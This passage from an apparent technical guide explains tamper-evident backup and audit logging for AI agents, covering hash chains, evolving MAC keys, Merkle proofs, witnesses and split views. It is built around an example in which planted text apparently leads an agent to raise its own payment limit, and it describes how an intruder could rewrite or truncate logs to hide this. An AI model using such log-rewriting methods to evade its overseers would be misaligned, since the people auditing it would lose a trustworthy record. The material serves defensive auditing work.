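An event may also show that a file changed without including the new text. The backup program then has to copy the file, and a second edit could arrive before it does. Copying after every event should be practical for agent state, as the sessions averaged 1.28 writes to state files and none had more than four. Periodic snapshots are still worth keeping alongside the stream. Applying Tuesday's recorded changes to the 07:00 snapshot should produce the 19:00 snapshot, and if it does not, the stream has missed something.

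A stream can become less detailed with age. Litestream merges small batches of changes into larger ones and can restore only to the end of a batch. By default it keeps about a day of history, so an operator who wants to examine a brief change weeks later has to lengthen that period in advance.

### When a backup does not arrive

A lack of new copies may mean that nothing has changed or that the backup program has stopped. Litestream, for example, writes no file when an ordinary check finds no new data. The sender should therefore report at regular times even when there is nothing to copy, and the receiver should raise an alarm when a report is late. An alarm that depends on the agent's machine is less useful because whatever stopped the backup could also stop the alarm. In a pull backup, the receiver detects the problem as soon as its connection fails.

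A missed backup needs quick attention, partly because clean-up jobs keep running. In an example from restic's documentation, a rule protects all snapshots from the last seven days, but the clean-up job runs eight days after the last genuine snapshot, so fake snapshots can again displace every genuine one. An alarm on the first day would give Marta about a week to stop the job.

A snapshot can arrive on time and still be empty or come from a folder that the agent no longer uses. The alarm should therefore also cover incomplete copies, such as those that restic reports with exit code 3, and snapshots that lack an expected file.

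### Test restores

Backup programs can check for damage that occurred in storage. The documentation for restic recommends running restic's `check` command regularly, and Borg has a similar command that can verify all the stored data. These checks would not detect a database that was already corrupt when the program copied it, because the backup would match the corrupt file. Borg's documentation suggests also looking at the contents by hand.

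Litestream's listing command "reports what is stored, not what can be replayed", so it can list a restore point that no longer works because the snapshot it builds on is gone. A dry run shows which files a restore would use, but checking that the agent works afterwards requires an actual restore.

Marta could restore Tuesday's 07:00 snapshot to a spare computer, check `AGENTS.md` for the £500 limit and start the agent. Before starting it, she should cut off its access to email and the bank, because the snapshot may include working credentials and scheduled tasks, and two copies of the agent might otherwise pay the same invoices. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* describes a similar precaution for moving an Enoch agent to another machine. The procedure blocks the old copy from acting and verifies the new one before activating it.

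A restore can fail partway through. Enoch returns to its earlier state if a conversion fails, but its developers have not demonstrated recovery from an interrupted rollback. It is therefore safer to restore from a copy of the snapshot and leave the original untouched until the agent is running again.

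## How does a chain of hashes reveal an edited record?

Each time Marta's backup system stores a snapshot, it can add a record to a log with the time and the hash of every file. If someone swaps a file in an old snapshot, the file's hash will no longer match the log, unless that person can edit the log too. A hash chain makes edits to the log easier to detect. The logging program calculates a hash for each record from that record and the previous record's hash, so an altered record no longer matches its stored hash.

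### Five linked records

The rule for calculating the chain is:

```
h_i = H( h_(i-1) || r_i )
```

Here `r_i` is record number i, `H` is a hash function such as SHA-256, and the two bars mean joining the previous hash and the new record into one string. The first record has no predecessor, so `h_0` is a fixed value, such as a row of zeros.

Marta's log might look like this on Wednesday morning. A real record would list every file, but this example lists only `AGENTS.md`. The hashes are again invented and cut to four characters.

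```
i   record r_i                            chain hash h_i
0   (starting value)                      0000
1   Mon 2 March 07:00   AGENTS.md 41d8    3fa1
2   Mon 2 March 19:00   AGENTS.md 41d8    c872
3   Tue 3 March 07:00   AGENTS.md 41d8    5b0e
4   Tue 3 March 19:00   AGENTS.md 7c1e    e419
5   Wed 4 March 07:00   AGENTS.md 7c1e    92d7
```

The file's hash changes between records 3 and 4 because the approval limit went from £500 to £5000 on Tuesday afternoon. To hide this timing, someone could put the £5000 version into Tuesday's 07:00 snapshot and change `41d8` to `7c1e` in record 3. The limit would then seem to have changed on Monday night, so Marta would have no reason to look at the emails the agent read on Tuesday.

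To check the log, a program starts at the top and recalculates each hash. Records 1 and 2 give `3fa1` and `c872`, which match the log. For record 3, the program hashes `c872` joined to the edited text and gets, say, `d6a3`, but the log contains `5b0e`, so the check fails at that record.

The useful result is the position of the first failure, because whether records 4 and 5 also fail depends on which hash the program uses next. If it uses the logged hash, `5b0e`, they pass, which suggests that `5b0e` is the original hash and that the text beside it has changed. If it uses the hash it computed, `d6a3`, they fail too, although nobody has edited them.

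The chain also reveals changes to the sequence of records. If someone removes record 2, record 3 follows record 1, and hashing `3fa1` together with record 3 does not give `5b0e`. Swapping two records or inserting a new one causes a similar mismatch.

A harmless formatting difference, such as an extra space, could also cause a mismatch because it changes the hash. The program therefore has to write the same record in exactly the same way every time. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a logging system for AI agents, uses a strict binary format for this reason. JSON, a common text format, allows the same number or set of fields to be written in several ways.

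### Rewriting the chain or cutting it short

The edit to record 3 was detectable only because the editor left the old chain hashes in place. Someone who can write to the whole log can replace `5b0e` with `d6a3`. Record 3 then passes, but record 4 fails, because the program originally calculated `e419` from `5b0e`. So the editor also recalculates the hash for record 4, giving, say, `0b57`, and then the hash for record 5, giving `1c60`. All five records now pass.

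Recalculating the hashes requires no secret and very little time. Bindschaedler and colleagues' complete system added about 48 microseconds per event. At that rate, someone could rebuild a chain of 100,000 records in about five seconds.

Cutting off the end of the log is easier still. If someone deletes records 4 and 5, the only ones showing the £5000 limit, the first three remain unchanged and pass every check. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents that work on genome design, explains that the beginning of a valid chain is always a valid chain. A shortened log therefore looks just like one that never had more entries.

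The same paper notes that one administrator controls both its log and the program that checks it. The chain therefore detects accidental damage and edits by people without special access, but the administrator could rewrite it. To detect that, someone else has to keep a copy of the latest hash.

### A checkpoint held elsewhere

A checkpoint records a log's length and latest hash. It is usually signed, and someone other than the log's writer keeps it. Suppose the backup system sent Marta's accountant the checkpoint "4 records, `e419`" at 19:05 on Tuesday. To check the log against it, Marta recalculates the chain and compares the fourth hash with the accountant's copy.

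| What someone does to the log | Checking the chain alone | Also comparing the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Edits record 3 and leaves the hashes | Fails at record 3 | Fails at record 3 |
| Edits record 3 and recalculates hashes 3 to 5 | Passes | Fails, because the fourth hash is `0b57` |
| Removes records 4 and 5 | Passes | Fails, because only three records remain |
| Edits record 5 and recalculates its hash | Passes | Passes |
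| Removes record 5 | Passes | Passes |

The last two rows pass because the system added record 5 after sending the checkpoint. Each record is unprotected until a checkpoint covers it, so the interval between checkpoints determines how much recent history someone could rewrite unnoticed.

A failed comparison shows that something in the first four records has changed, but not which record. Older checkpoints can narrow this down. If the accountant also has "2 records, `c872`" from Monday evening and that still matches, the change must be in record 3 or 4. Marta would need another copy of the log to find out what the record originally contained.

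Storing the latest hash outside the log's own system is called anchoring. Bindschaedler and colleagues anchored their log to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Anchoring once every 100 events cost $2.30 per 100,000 events, though up to 100 of the latest events may not be anchored yet. The researchers consider write-once storage sufficient for a firm's internal audits, and a public blockchain worthwhile when two organisations in a dispute have not agreed in advance whose records to trust. Marta could therefore keep her checkpoints in a locked storage bucket under a separate account.

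### Linked timestamps

Hash chains of this kind originated as a way to prove when a digital document existed. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) compares this with keeping a laboratory notebook. Unlike a digital file, a notebook has numbered, sewn-in pages, so it is hard to remove or insert one without leaving signs.

A client could send each document to a service that keeps a dated copy. Sending only the hash is better, because the service never sees the contents and has little to store. But the service could still issue a certificate with a false date to help a client.

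Haber and Stornetta address this by linking the certificates. Each one contains the time, client and document hash from the previous request, plus a hash of the previous certificate's linking information. The service also tells each client who made the next request. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next client for theirs, check that the two are consistent, and then do the same with the client after that.

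The service could backdate a document only by inserting the document's hash into certificates that other clients already hold. It cannot postdate a document, because the certificate would have to include details of requests that nobody has made yet. The remaining way to cheat is to prepare a chain of false certificates long enough that a sceptic gives up before reaching the end. This is like rewriting all of Marta's log, and the other clients' certificates serve the same purpose as her accountant's checkpoint.

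The 1991 paper also suggests that a company could add the hash of every document it creates to a daily log and have only the log timestamped each evening. This would reveal both altered and missing documents. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) proposes combining many hashes into one and printing the result in a newspaper advertisement. Libraries would keep the newspaper on microfilm, so a forger would have to alter copies in many places.

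Routine timestamping is useful partly because people seldom know in advance which documents will become incriminating, and by the time they find out, it is too late to alter them. This reasoning applies well to an agent's accidental mistakes but less well to a planned edit, because whoever plans the edit already knows which record will matter and can try to interfere before the next checkpoint.

Old chains also depend on their hash function remaining secure. If someone found a practical way to make two different records with the same hash, they could substitute one for the other without breaking the chain. Bayer and colleagues propose timestamping the old document and its certificate together under a stronger method before the old method fails. They corrected the 1991 paper on this point, because renewing only the certificate would leave the document open to substitution. An operator who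 keeps agent logs for many years would need to do the same with the records and their checkpoints.

### A key that changes after every entry

Linked timestamps need no secret key. According to Haber and Stornetta's *Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, they depend on one-way hash functions and on certain hash values remaining available. A log on a machine that is often offline cannot rely on those values remaining available, because hours of entries may accumulate before anyone else receives a hash.

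In the meantime, the logging program can use a secret key to calculate a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag that nobody without the key can produce. *BioFirewall* supports a keyed chain, which protects against someone who can write to the log but doesn't have the key. But an intruder who takes over the logging program also gets the key and, if the key never changes, could rewrite the log from the beginning.

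Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, address this by changing the key after every entry. They describe the procedure in the conference version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key, `k_1`. For each entry, the logging machine then does the following, in simplified form:

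```
1. Authenticate the entry:   t_i     = MAC( k_i, h_i )
2. Derive the next key:      k_(i+1) = H( k_i )
3. Erase the old key:        delete k_i
```

Suppose an intruder takes over the machine that writes Marta's log just after record 4 is written on Tuesday evening. The intruder finds the records, their hashes, their tags and one key, `k_5`. Changing record 3 also changes `h_3` and `h_4`, which are easy to recalculate. But their new tags require `k_3` and `k_4`, and the machine has erased both. The intruder cannot work back from `k_5` to `k_4`, because a hash function is practical to compute in only one direction.

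The trusted machine still has `k_1`, so it can derive every later key and check every tag. If the intruder changes record 3, the old tag no longer matches the new hash. Schneier and Kelsey also derive a separate encryption key for each entry from the same secret, which stops the intruder from reading earlier entries. This would be useful if a log of agent activity contained passwords or private messages.

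The timing of the third step matters because an intruder who arrives after the program has tagged record 4 but before it has erased `k_4` can forge that record too. The erasure must also be permanent, which may be difficult on a machine with frequent backups. A snapshot of the whole machine could preserve a key that the program has just deleted, and anyone who can read the snapshot could forge entries from that point on.

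### What a break-in still allows

From record 5 onwards, the intruder has the right keys and can write anything. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes an email in which Kelsey gives the condition that the machine must be uncompromised when it writes the entries. Schneier and Kelsey point out that an intruder could even log a fake attack hours after the real one. The log therefore cannot establish when the break-in happened or which recent entries are genuine.

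The intruder can also delete entries. Someone who has only `k_5` and removes records 3 and 4 cannot write a replacement for record 3, so the log has to end at record 2. Schneier and Kelsey expected the trusted machine to notice the deletion at its next contact. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, object that the machine would notice only if it knew how many entries to expect, because the remaining tags are all valid.

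This objection is weaker for Marta's log, which should gain a record at 07:00 and 19:00 every day. A log of tool calls gains entries only when the agent does something, so it would also need regular entries, like the reports a backup program sends when it has nothing to copy.

Ma and Tsudik propose that the program fold each new tag into a running total and delete the separate tag. An intruder who cuts off the last records has no valid total for the shorter log and cannot extract one from the current total. But an old copy of the log with its old total would still pass the check, and a backup system may well contain such a copy, so the trusted machine still needs to know the expected length.

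Checking only the latest tag can miss an edit. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, a partly trusted person can recalculate the hash chain and send its last hash and tag to the trusted machine for checking. But Tuesday's intruder could edit record 3, recalculate all the hashes and tag record 5 with the genuine `k_5`. As Ma and Tsudik explain, the last tag would pass, and the edit would stay hidden until the trusted machine received the whole log and checked every tag.

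An operator with a good connection may not need evolving keys. Schneier and Kelsey write that a machine with a constant, reliable link should send each new entry to the trusted machine immediately. They designed their method for machines without such a link, and suggest basing the frequency of contact on how often one expects a break-in. Marta's office computer is normally online, so its records can go straight to the backup system. Evolving keys would mainly protect records waiting to be sent during an outage.

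### The audit chain in aiAuthZ

Hash chains are still uncommon in tools for monitoring agents. In June 2026, Seyedkazemi Ardebili (*NovaFabric*, 2026) read the official documentation of eleven such tools and found none that made its stored records tamper-evident. Several research systems do, including the one in *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026).

aiAuthZ is a gateway that decides whether an agent may make a particular tool call. It runs on a separate machine for which the agent has no credentials, and it adds a row to its audit log for every decision. In Marta's workshop, the log could show that the gateway had allowed the £2,300 payment, but not the old wording of `AGENTS.md`.

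Each row contains a sequence number, the previous row's hash and its own hash. The gateway calculates each row's hash by applying SHA-256 to the previous hash, the sequence number and the row's main fields in a fixed JSON format. A checking function recalculates the chain from its starting value and reports the first break, which it identifies as a gap in the numbering, a wrong previous hash, or a row whose contents do not match its hash.

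The design also lets an operator delete private data without breaking the chain. The row hashes cover hashes of the message contents, while the encrypted contents are stored in separate columns. After the retention period, the gateway clears those columns, marks the rows as redacted and records the redaction as a new entry. The chain still passes verification, and the decisions remain readable. Someone who can guess the possible wordings of a short message may still be able to identify its contents by hashing each guess and comparing the results with the stored hash.

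Kodathala writes that the chain detects edits and deletions on its own, but for deletions this is true only if a later row survives. If someone removes the last twenty rows, the remaining row numbers have no gap and every hash still matches. Bindschaedler and colleagues are more exact about their own chain, writing that anyone who holds a later entry can detect that the end is missing.

Kodathala acknowledges that someone with enough access to replace the entire audit database could recalculate every row's hash. Only an external anchor, a hash saved earlier in a separate place, would reveal the rewrite. The gateway supplies its latest hash on request, but the operator has to save it regularly, for example in an object-locked bucket or a public log that independent witnesses check. Zhao and colleagues point out that even an anchor cannot reveal entries that were never recorded.

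## How can an outsider check that a long log has only grown?

Suppose Marta claims the £2,300 from an insurer, which asks for evidence that the approval limit was still £500 on Tuesday morning. If her log is a hash chain, the insurer has to recalculate every hash from Tuesday's record to the latest checkpoint. This is easy with two records a day, but a log of an agent's tool calls may contain millions of entries, and Marta may not want an insurer to see them all. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs, lets her prove the same thing with a handful of hashes.

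### Eight snapshots in a Merkle tree

By Thursday evening Marta's log has eight records, one for each snapshot. The logging program hashes each record to get the leaf hashes L1 to L8. It joins these in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until a single hash, the root, remains.

```
                     R8
            _________|_________
           E                   F
       ____|____           ____|____
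      A         B         C         D
     / \       / \       / \       / \
   L1   L2   L3   L4   L5   L6   L7   L8
   Mon  Mon  Tue  Tue  Wed  Wed  Thu  Thu
   07   19   07   19   07   19   07   19
```

A, for example, is the hash of L1 and L2 joined together. Editing record 3 would change L3, and therefore B, E and the root R8. A checkpoint for this log gives its length and root, here "8 records, R8".

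Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, describes PunkGo, a program that logs the actions of AI agents and calculates its hashes like this:

```
leaf:         H( 0x00 || record )
all others:   H( 0x01 || left hash || right hash )
```

The different first bytes stop anyone from presenting two joined hashes as if they were a record.

### Proving that the log contains a snapshot

Marta gives the insurer Tuesday morning's `AGENTS.md` and record 3, which contains that file's hash. She adds three hashes from the tree: L4, A and F. The insurer hashes record 3 to get L3 and works upwards:

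```
L3 and L4   give   B
A  and B    give   E
E  and F    give   R8
```

If the result matches the root in the accountant's checkpoint from Thursday evening, record 3 is the third record of that log. The three hashes are an inclusion proof. At 32 bytes each, they total 96 bytes, and the insurer never sees the other seven records. Marta would have to break SHA-256 to pass off a different record 3.

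### Proving that the earlier records have not changed

The accountant has a checkpoint from Wednesday evening, when the log contained six records and its root was R6. The accountant wants to know whether the eight-record log still begins with the same six.

On Wednesday the tree had no L7 or L8, so it had no D or F either, and its root joined E directly with C. The logging program now sends E, C and D, and the accountant uses them to calculate both roots:

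```
old root:   E and C   give   R6

new root:   C and D   give   F
            E and F   give   R8
```

If both results match the checkpoints, the log has only grown. E covers records 1 to 4 and C covers records 5 and 6, so both roots cover the same first six records, while D covers the two new ones. This is a consistency proof, and again it takes three hashes.

Suppose someone edited record 3 on Thursday and recalculated the whole tree, which would change E. The program could not then send any value of E that gives the accountant both the right old root and the right new one, because the original E gives the wrong new root and the new E gives the wrong old root.

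Doubling the log adds one level to the tree and one hash to an inclusion proof. An inclusion proof for a log of n entries therefore needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. That is 10 hashes for a thousand entries and 20 hashes (640 bytes) for a million. Consistency proofs grow at the same rate, but some need one more hash. For example, proving that a log grew from seven entries to eight takes four hashes rather than three. Zhang measured four hashes at 10 entries and 14 at 10,000, which matches the formula.

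### A log of 80 million events

The consistency check for logs of this kind goes back to *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009). Merkle trees were already used to detect changes in a fixed set of data. The paper added an efficient way to prove that each new version of a growing log keeps all earlier entries unchanged.

Researchers built a prototype and tested it on the system logs of thirteen university servers. The logs contained four million events from 106 hours, which the researchers replayed twenty times to make 80 million. The prototype needed about 3 KB of data to prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log, while a hash chain would have needed an average of 40 million hashes, or 800 MB.

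By the growth rule, a proof for 80 million entries should need only 27 hashes, or 864 bytes at 32 bytes each. The prototype's proofs were larger partly because each one also contained the path to the newest entry. Each hash was only 20 bytes but came with another 20 bytes of searchable details about the events beneath it.

A single processor core could add 1,750 events per second, spending 83% of its time signing a new checkpoint after every event. Crosby and Wallach calculated that the rate would rise to 10,500 if another processor did the signing. The original servers had produced about ten events per second. The system produced 8,600 inclusion proofs per second for the latest five million events, because their data was in memory. For events chosen from the whole log, the disk limited the rate to 32 per second. Consistency proofs grew from 1,200 to 2,500 bytes as the gap between the checkpoints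 increased from about two events to two million.

Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle for an agent's log, because a personal agent typically takes hundreds to low thousands of actions a day, according to Zhang.

Someone must also ask for the proofs, which is a harder requirement to meet. Unlike Schneier and Kelsey, Crosby and Wallach assume that the logging machine may be dishonest from the start. Their design relies on clients passing each new checkpoint to auditors immediately, and on at least one auditor being honest. If the logging machine's operator knows that nobody will check a checkpoint, the operator can falsify the history it covers.

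Auditors can save work by checking a random sample of checkpoints, since an operator who tampers regularly will almost certainly be caught eventually. Someone who needs to tamper only once is much more likely to avoid detection. If auditors check one checkpoint in ten, they have a 90% chance of missing a single false one.

### Finding entries and deleting them

The insurer might also ask for every snapshot in which `AGENTS.md` changed. An inclusion proof can show that each snapshot Marta hands over is in the log, but not that she has handed over all of them. Crosby and Wallach solve this by adding flags to the tree. The backup program flags a record when `AGENTS.md` has changed, and each hash higher up is flagged if either of the two hashes below it is. The program includes the flags in the data it hashes, so nobody can alter them later without changing the root.

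In Marta's log, record 4 is the only flagged record, so B, E and R8 above it are flagged too. She sends the insurer record 4 with L3, A and F, none of which is flagged, so the insurer can see that no other record is flagged. This works only if the backup program set the flags correctly.

The same method can show that a clean-up job deleted only what a retention rule allowed. In a test on the original four million events, the researchers kept the events of one server, 1.92% of the total, and could discard 95.1% of the tree. The remaining hashes prove that no deleted branch contained an event from that server. After the clean-up, nobody can produce proofs for checkpoints issued within a deleted stretch, so auditors have to check those beforehand.

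### What Certificate Transparency does with the same tree

The best-known use of these proofs is on the web. When a browser connects to a bank, it uses a certificate to check that an encryption key belongs to the bank's site. The organisations that issue certificates, called certificate authorities, have sometimes issued them to the wrong people. Certificate Transparency, published as RFC 6962 in 2013, records certificates in public append-only logs so that site owners can look for any they did not request. In *Auditable logs?*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Nordberg (2014) says that Certificate Transparency uses the kind of Merkle tree that Crosby and Wallach describe. According to Zhang, the system now protects billions of certificates.

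A site owner can ask for an inclusion proof for a certificate, and anyone who has kept an old checkpoint can ask for a consistency proof. Both proofs work just as well for a private log of agent state. The records need only contain hashes, so Marta can publish her checkpoints without revealing what the agent remembers, although the checkpoints show how many records the log contains.

Finding people to watch the log is harder. Website owners have a reason to watch the certificate logs, but nobody outside the workshop has much reason to watch Marta's. Zhang acknowledges this problem for PunkGo, which runs on a person's own computer. Conflicting histories can be detected only if at least two independent parties compare roots, so the owner has to publish the roots or send them to someone else. Crosby and Wallach imagined accounting firms running programs that audit their customers' logs, which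 would suit Marta's accountant.

### Two histories for two readers

A consistency proof shows that the log at a later checkpoint extends the log at an earlier one, but it does not show that other readers received the same checkpoints. For example, a dishonest workshop owner might have raised the approval limit himself on Monday. His accountant has the checkpoints of the genuine log. When the insurer asks for evidence, the owner builds a second log in which the limit stays at £500 until Tuesday afternoon, signs a checkpoint for it and sends that checkpoint with a valid inclusion proof. He can keep adding records to both logs, and every proof that either reader requests will pass.

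In a split view, a log's operator shows different versions of the log to different people. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this by creating ten alternative versions of a 10,000-event log, each branching off at a different position. Their hash chain and Merkle tree detected none of them, because each version was valid on its own. Comparing the versions with tree roots stored on a blockchain exposed all ten. The hash chain alone also missed edits and deletions of the last event, but the tree detected them because the program had already stored a root covering that event.

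The accountant and the insurer can expose the owner by comparing checkpoints. If both checkpoints cover eight records but their roots differ, the owner has signed two histories, and anyone with his public key can verify that. If the lengths differ, they can ask him for a consistency proof from the shorter log to the longer one, which he won't be able to supply.

The designers of Certificate Transparency recognised this risk and suggested that readers exchange checkpoints but, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili explains, left the method to later work. His system, NovaFabric, uses a later protocol by Syta and colleagues in which independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before a reader accepts it.

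### What a witness checks

A witness does the comparing on behalf of readers who may never meet. *The Agent Record* (2026), a draft specification for logs of agents' identity, history and memory, gives the procedure. At regular intervals, five minutes in the system it describes, a witness:

1. fetches the latest checkpoint;
2. checks the log operator's signature;
3. checks a consistency proof from the last checkpoint that the witness itself saw;
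4. signs the new checkpoint;
5. publishes that signature where the log operator cannot write.

The witness needs only hashes and record counts, so it can check the log without access to an agent's memory. Its signature shows only that the log has grown correctly since the previous check.

A witness's first signature on a log is much less useful than later ones because the witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare. Someone hiding a rewrite could create this situation by renaming the log or deleting the witness's stored data. Under the draft, verifying programs therefore must not treat a first signature as evidence of continuity. A witness's refusal to sign counts as evidence against the checkpoint.

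Two outside reviewers each found a case of a more basic mistake in the software published with the draft, in which the program took the public key for checking a signature from the file it was checking. A forger could invent a history, sign it with a new key and enclose the matching public key, and the check would pass. The revised draft requires the reader to obtain at least one key by another route. The developers then found that their program would also accept forged inclusion and consistency proofs for logs of more than 2³² entries (about 4.3 billion), because a calculation overflowed. Marta's log will never be that long, but a forger could have claimed that it was.

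Even honest witnesses may not expose a split view on their own. If the dishonest owner always shows one version to witness X and the other to witness Y, each witness sees a log that has only grown, and signs it. The draft lets a reader accept a checkpoint signed by one chosen witness, so an accountant who relies on X and an insurer who relies on Y could accept different histories until someone compares them.

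Requiring several signatures from an agreed group closes this gap. If both readers require signatures from at least two of the same three witnesses, any two checkpoints they accept will share a witness. If that witness is honest, it will not sign the second version. To tolerate one dishonest witness, the readers could require signatures from three of four witnesses, because any two such sets share at least two witnesses.

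### Witnesses, timestamps and blockchains

A checkpoint can also go onto a public blockchain or to a timestamp authority, a service that signs a hash together with the current time. Each arrangement requires the reader to trust a different party.

| | Witnesses | Timestamp authority | Public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the reader trusts | Enough witnesses to be honest and independent of the log's owner | The authority to keep correct time and protect its signing key | The network as a whole to remain available and preserve its history |
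| Delay | Up to five minutes in the system described in *The Agent Record* | One request and reply | Time to fill a batch, plus confirmation by the network |
| Cost | No fee in that system, but someone must run the witnesses | Low, in the judgement of Bindschaedler and colleagues | $0.23 to $22.95 per 100,000 events on a cheap network |
| Exposes a split view | Yes, if readers share witnesses or compare results | No | Yes, if readers agree whose entries count |

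The costs and delays come from different systems. Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test the alternatives against each other, so their comparison of trust and cost is a reasoned assessment.

A timestamp authority signs any hash it receives, so the dishonest owner could have both of his logs stamped. The stamps would still show when each checkpoint existed, so a log he invented for the insurer after the claim would have no stamp from Tuesday. But if he had planned the deception and had both versions stamped every evening, the insurer could not detect it from the stamps.

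Blockchain costs depend mainly on the network and on how often the owner stores a root. The range in the table is for a layer-2 network, which bundles transactions before recording them on the main Ethereum blockchain. The lower figure is for one root per 1,000 events. If the agent produces one event per second, that leaves up to 17 minutes of history unprotected. Storing one root per ten events shortens that to ten seconds and costs $22.95, or $68,850 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work on a test network and calculated the fees from assumed prices, so the dollar amounts will change.

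These differences are small for Marta. At the same assumed prices, storing a root after each of her two daily snapshots would cost less than $2 a year on the layer-2 network, but about $5,000 on Ethereum itself.

Two parties who choose a public blockchain because they have no agreed intermediary still need to know which account belongs to the log's owner. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the owner publishes this information separately. If the account stores two roots for the same batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. The dishonest owner could get around this rule by using a second account, unless the insurer knew which account was genuine. The blockchain holds only the root, so Marta must still keep her snapshots and proofs.

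Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, cautions that a root on a blockchain shows only that the data existed by the time the network accepted it, and the event may have happened much earlier. When several agents submit roots at once, fees or network delays can affect their order on the blockchain, so investigators need sequence numbers in the log to reconstruct the order of events. Brömme presents the design without testing it, and accepts that a timestamp authority or transparency log could replace the blockchain. The paper also suggests anchoring important events immediately and routine ones in batches. Marta's backup system could send out a checkpoint as soon as `AGENTS.md` changes and leave changes to the daily notes until the evening.

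### What the agent proposals of 2026 built and tested

Four proposals from 2026 apply Merkle trees to agents, and their evidence varies a good deal.

| Proposal | What it records | What its developers tested | Outside check on the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| PunkGo (Zhang) | Actions that an agent submits | Edits, both kinds of proof, speed | Can export roots, but does not compare them |
| Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues) | Tool calls, approvals and their results | Edits, deletions, reordering, split views, cost | Blockchain, which they tested |
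| NovaFabric (Seyedkazemi Ardebili) | A complete agent run | Three kinds of tampering | Timestamps and witnesses |
| *The Agent Record* | An agent's keys, events and hashes of its memory | No measurements; outside reviews of the code | Witnesses, in a working system |

In PunkGo's main tampering test, Zhang recorded five actions, then changed the third directly in the database. The third action's inclusion proof no longer matched the original root. A separately written program confirmed all ten genuine inclusion proofs it was given. A consistency proof also passed after the log grew from 10 entries to 15. Logging an action took about 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and the system handled roughly 400 actions per second.

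The proofs stayed small as the log grew, but they became slow to generate. PunkGo loads every hash in the tree before selecting the few it needs, which took 19 milliseconds at 10,000 entries. A test with 100,000 entries was impractical. Zhang regards the slowness as a fault in the program that better loading would fix, and Crosby and Wallach's results support that view.

More seriously for Marta, PunkGo does not defend against a person or agent with administrator rights on the same computer. They could rebuild the whole tree, just as an intruder can recalculate a hash chain. The tampering test succeeded because the tester still had the old root.

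Agent Flight Recorder has the broadest tampering tests of the four. Its complete version detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split view, and raised no false alarms. However, the events were synthetic, and the researchers ran each tampering test once, at ten chosen positions. The results confirm that the hashing works as designed. They don't show how well the system would resist an attacker looking for mistakes in its software, and the faults in the draft's published program suggest that this matters.

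NovaFabric packages the record of a run with a signature and a trusted timestamp, then adds it to a Merkle log that witnesses sign. In tests, it rejected a record with an altered field, one with its seal removed and one with a changed timestamp. None of the tests involved a split view, so they provide little evidence of how well the witnesses work. Seyedkazemi Ardebili labels the witness feature experimental. He also designed an export that an outsider could check with standard tools, but no independent program has checked one yet. Whoever holds the signing key can still sign a false record, which will pass the later checks.

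*The Agent Record* is already in use at a registry that, by its own account, serves more than 600 agents. It is an individual Internet-Draft, a document that its author has submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Internet-Drafts are unfinished work and expire after six months at most; this one expires on 13 February 2027. Its intended status is "Informational", so it is not intended to become a standard. Before releasing a first version, its developers require two independent teams to write verifying programs from the text alone and reach identical results, but nobody had written such a program at the time of the draft.

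The draft is the only one of the four built around an agent's stored memory. An agent computes the SHA-256 hash of a memory file and adds the hash, but not the file, to the registry's log as a "seal", preferably signed with the agent's key. At the start of the next session, the agent or anyone else with the file can recompute the hash. A match shows that the file is byte for byte the same as when the agent sealed it.

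A mismatch is harder to interpret because agents such as OpenClaw write to memory constantly. The draft treats a mismatch as evidence of tampering, but if Marta's agent had sealed `MEMORY.md` at 07:00 on Tuesday, its own harmless note about Friday deliveries would have caused one by lunchtime. Sealing the file after every legitimate change would prevent these false alarms. But if planted text misled the agent, the agent would seal the attacker's version too, and every later check would pass.

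## How can an unauthorised change be told from a normal update?

Comparing hashes would show Marta that `AGENTS.md` changed on Tuesday, because its hash went from `41d8` to `7c1e`. But the hash would have changed in the same way if she had asked the agent that afternoon to raise the limit to £5,000, because the agent's account would have written the same bytes to the same file. Whether the edit was allowed depends on what Marta decided, and the file doesn't record that.

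Chen and colleagues state this limit formally. Let π(x) be everything that a monitoring program receives about an operation x, such as the account, the file, the type of operation and the change in size. If an attacker's edit a and a legitimate edit b give π(a) = π(b), the program cannot tell them apart. A program that also receives the new text, or a list of approved edits, may be able to distinguish them.

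### Integrity checking before AI agents

File-integrity monitoring means comparing files with stored hashes. A well-known early tool is Tripwire, which Gene Kim and Eugene Spafford released for Unix computers in November 1992. Thousands of sites were using it by the time Kim and Spafford wrote *Experiences with Tripwire* (1994). Tripwire stores a hash of each file along with details such as its size, owner and permissions, and later reports any differences.

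*The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) points out that most files on a computer are supposed to change. A report that lists every change can hide the one that matters, so Tripwire lets an administrator choose which changes to report for each file. For a read-only file, it reports any change except to the time the file was last read. For a growing log, it ignores growth and changes to the contents, but reports if the file shrinks. This keeps the reports short, but someone could replace a log entry with another of the same length without triggering a report.

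When an administrator decides that a change was harmless, they need to update Tripwire's list of hashes, or the same change will appear in every later report. In interactive mode, they decide on each file in turn. Kim and Spafford advise against automating this step too far, because reviewing the updates is as important as reviewing the reports. The administrator has to judge whether a change was authorised, since the hash shows only that the file changed. Users told Kim and Spafford that Tripwire had detected changes made by intruders, by colleagues who hadn't announced their updates, and in one case by a failing disk.

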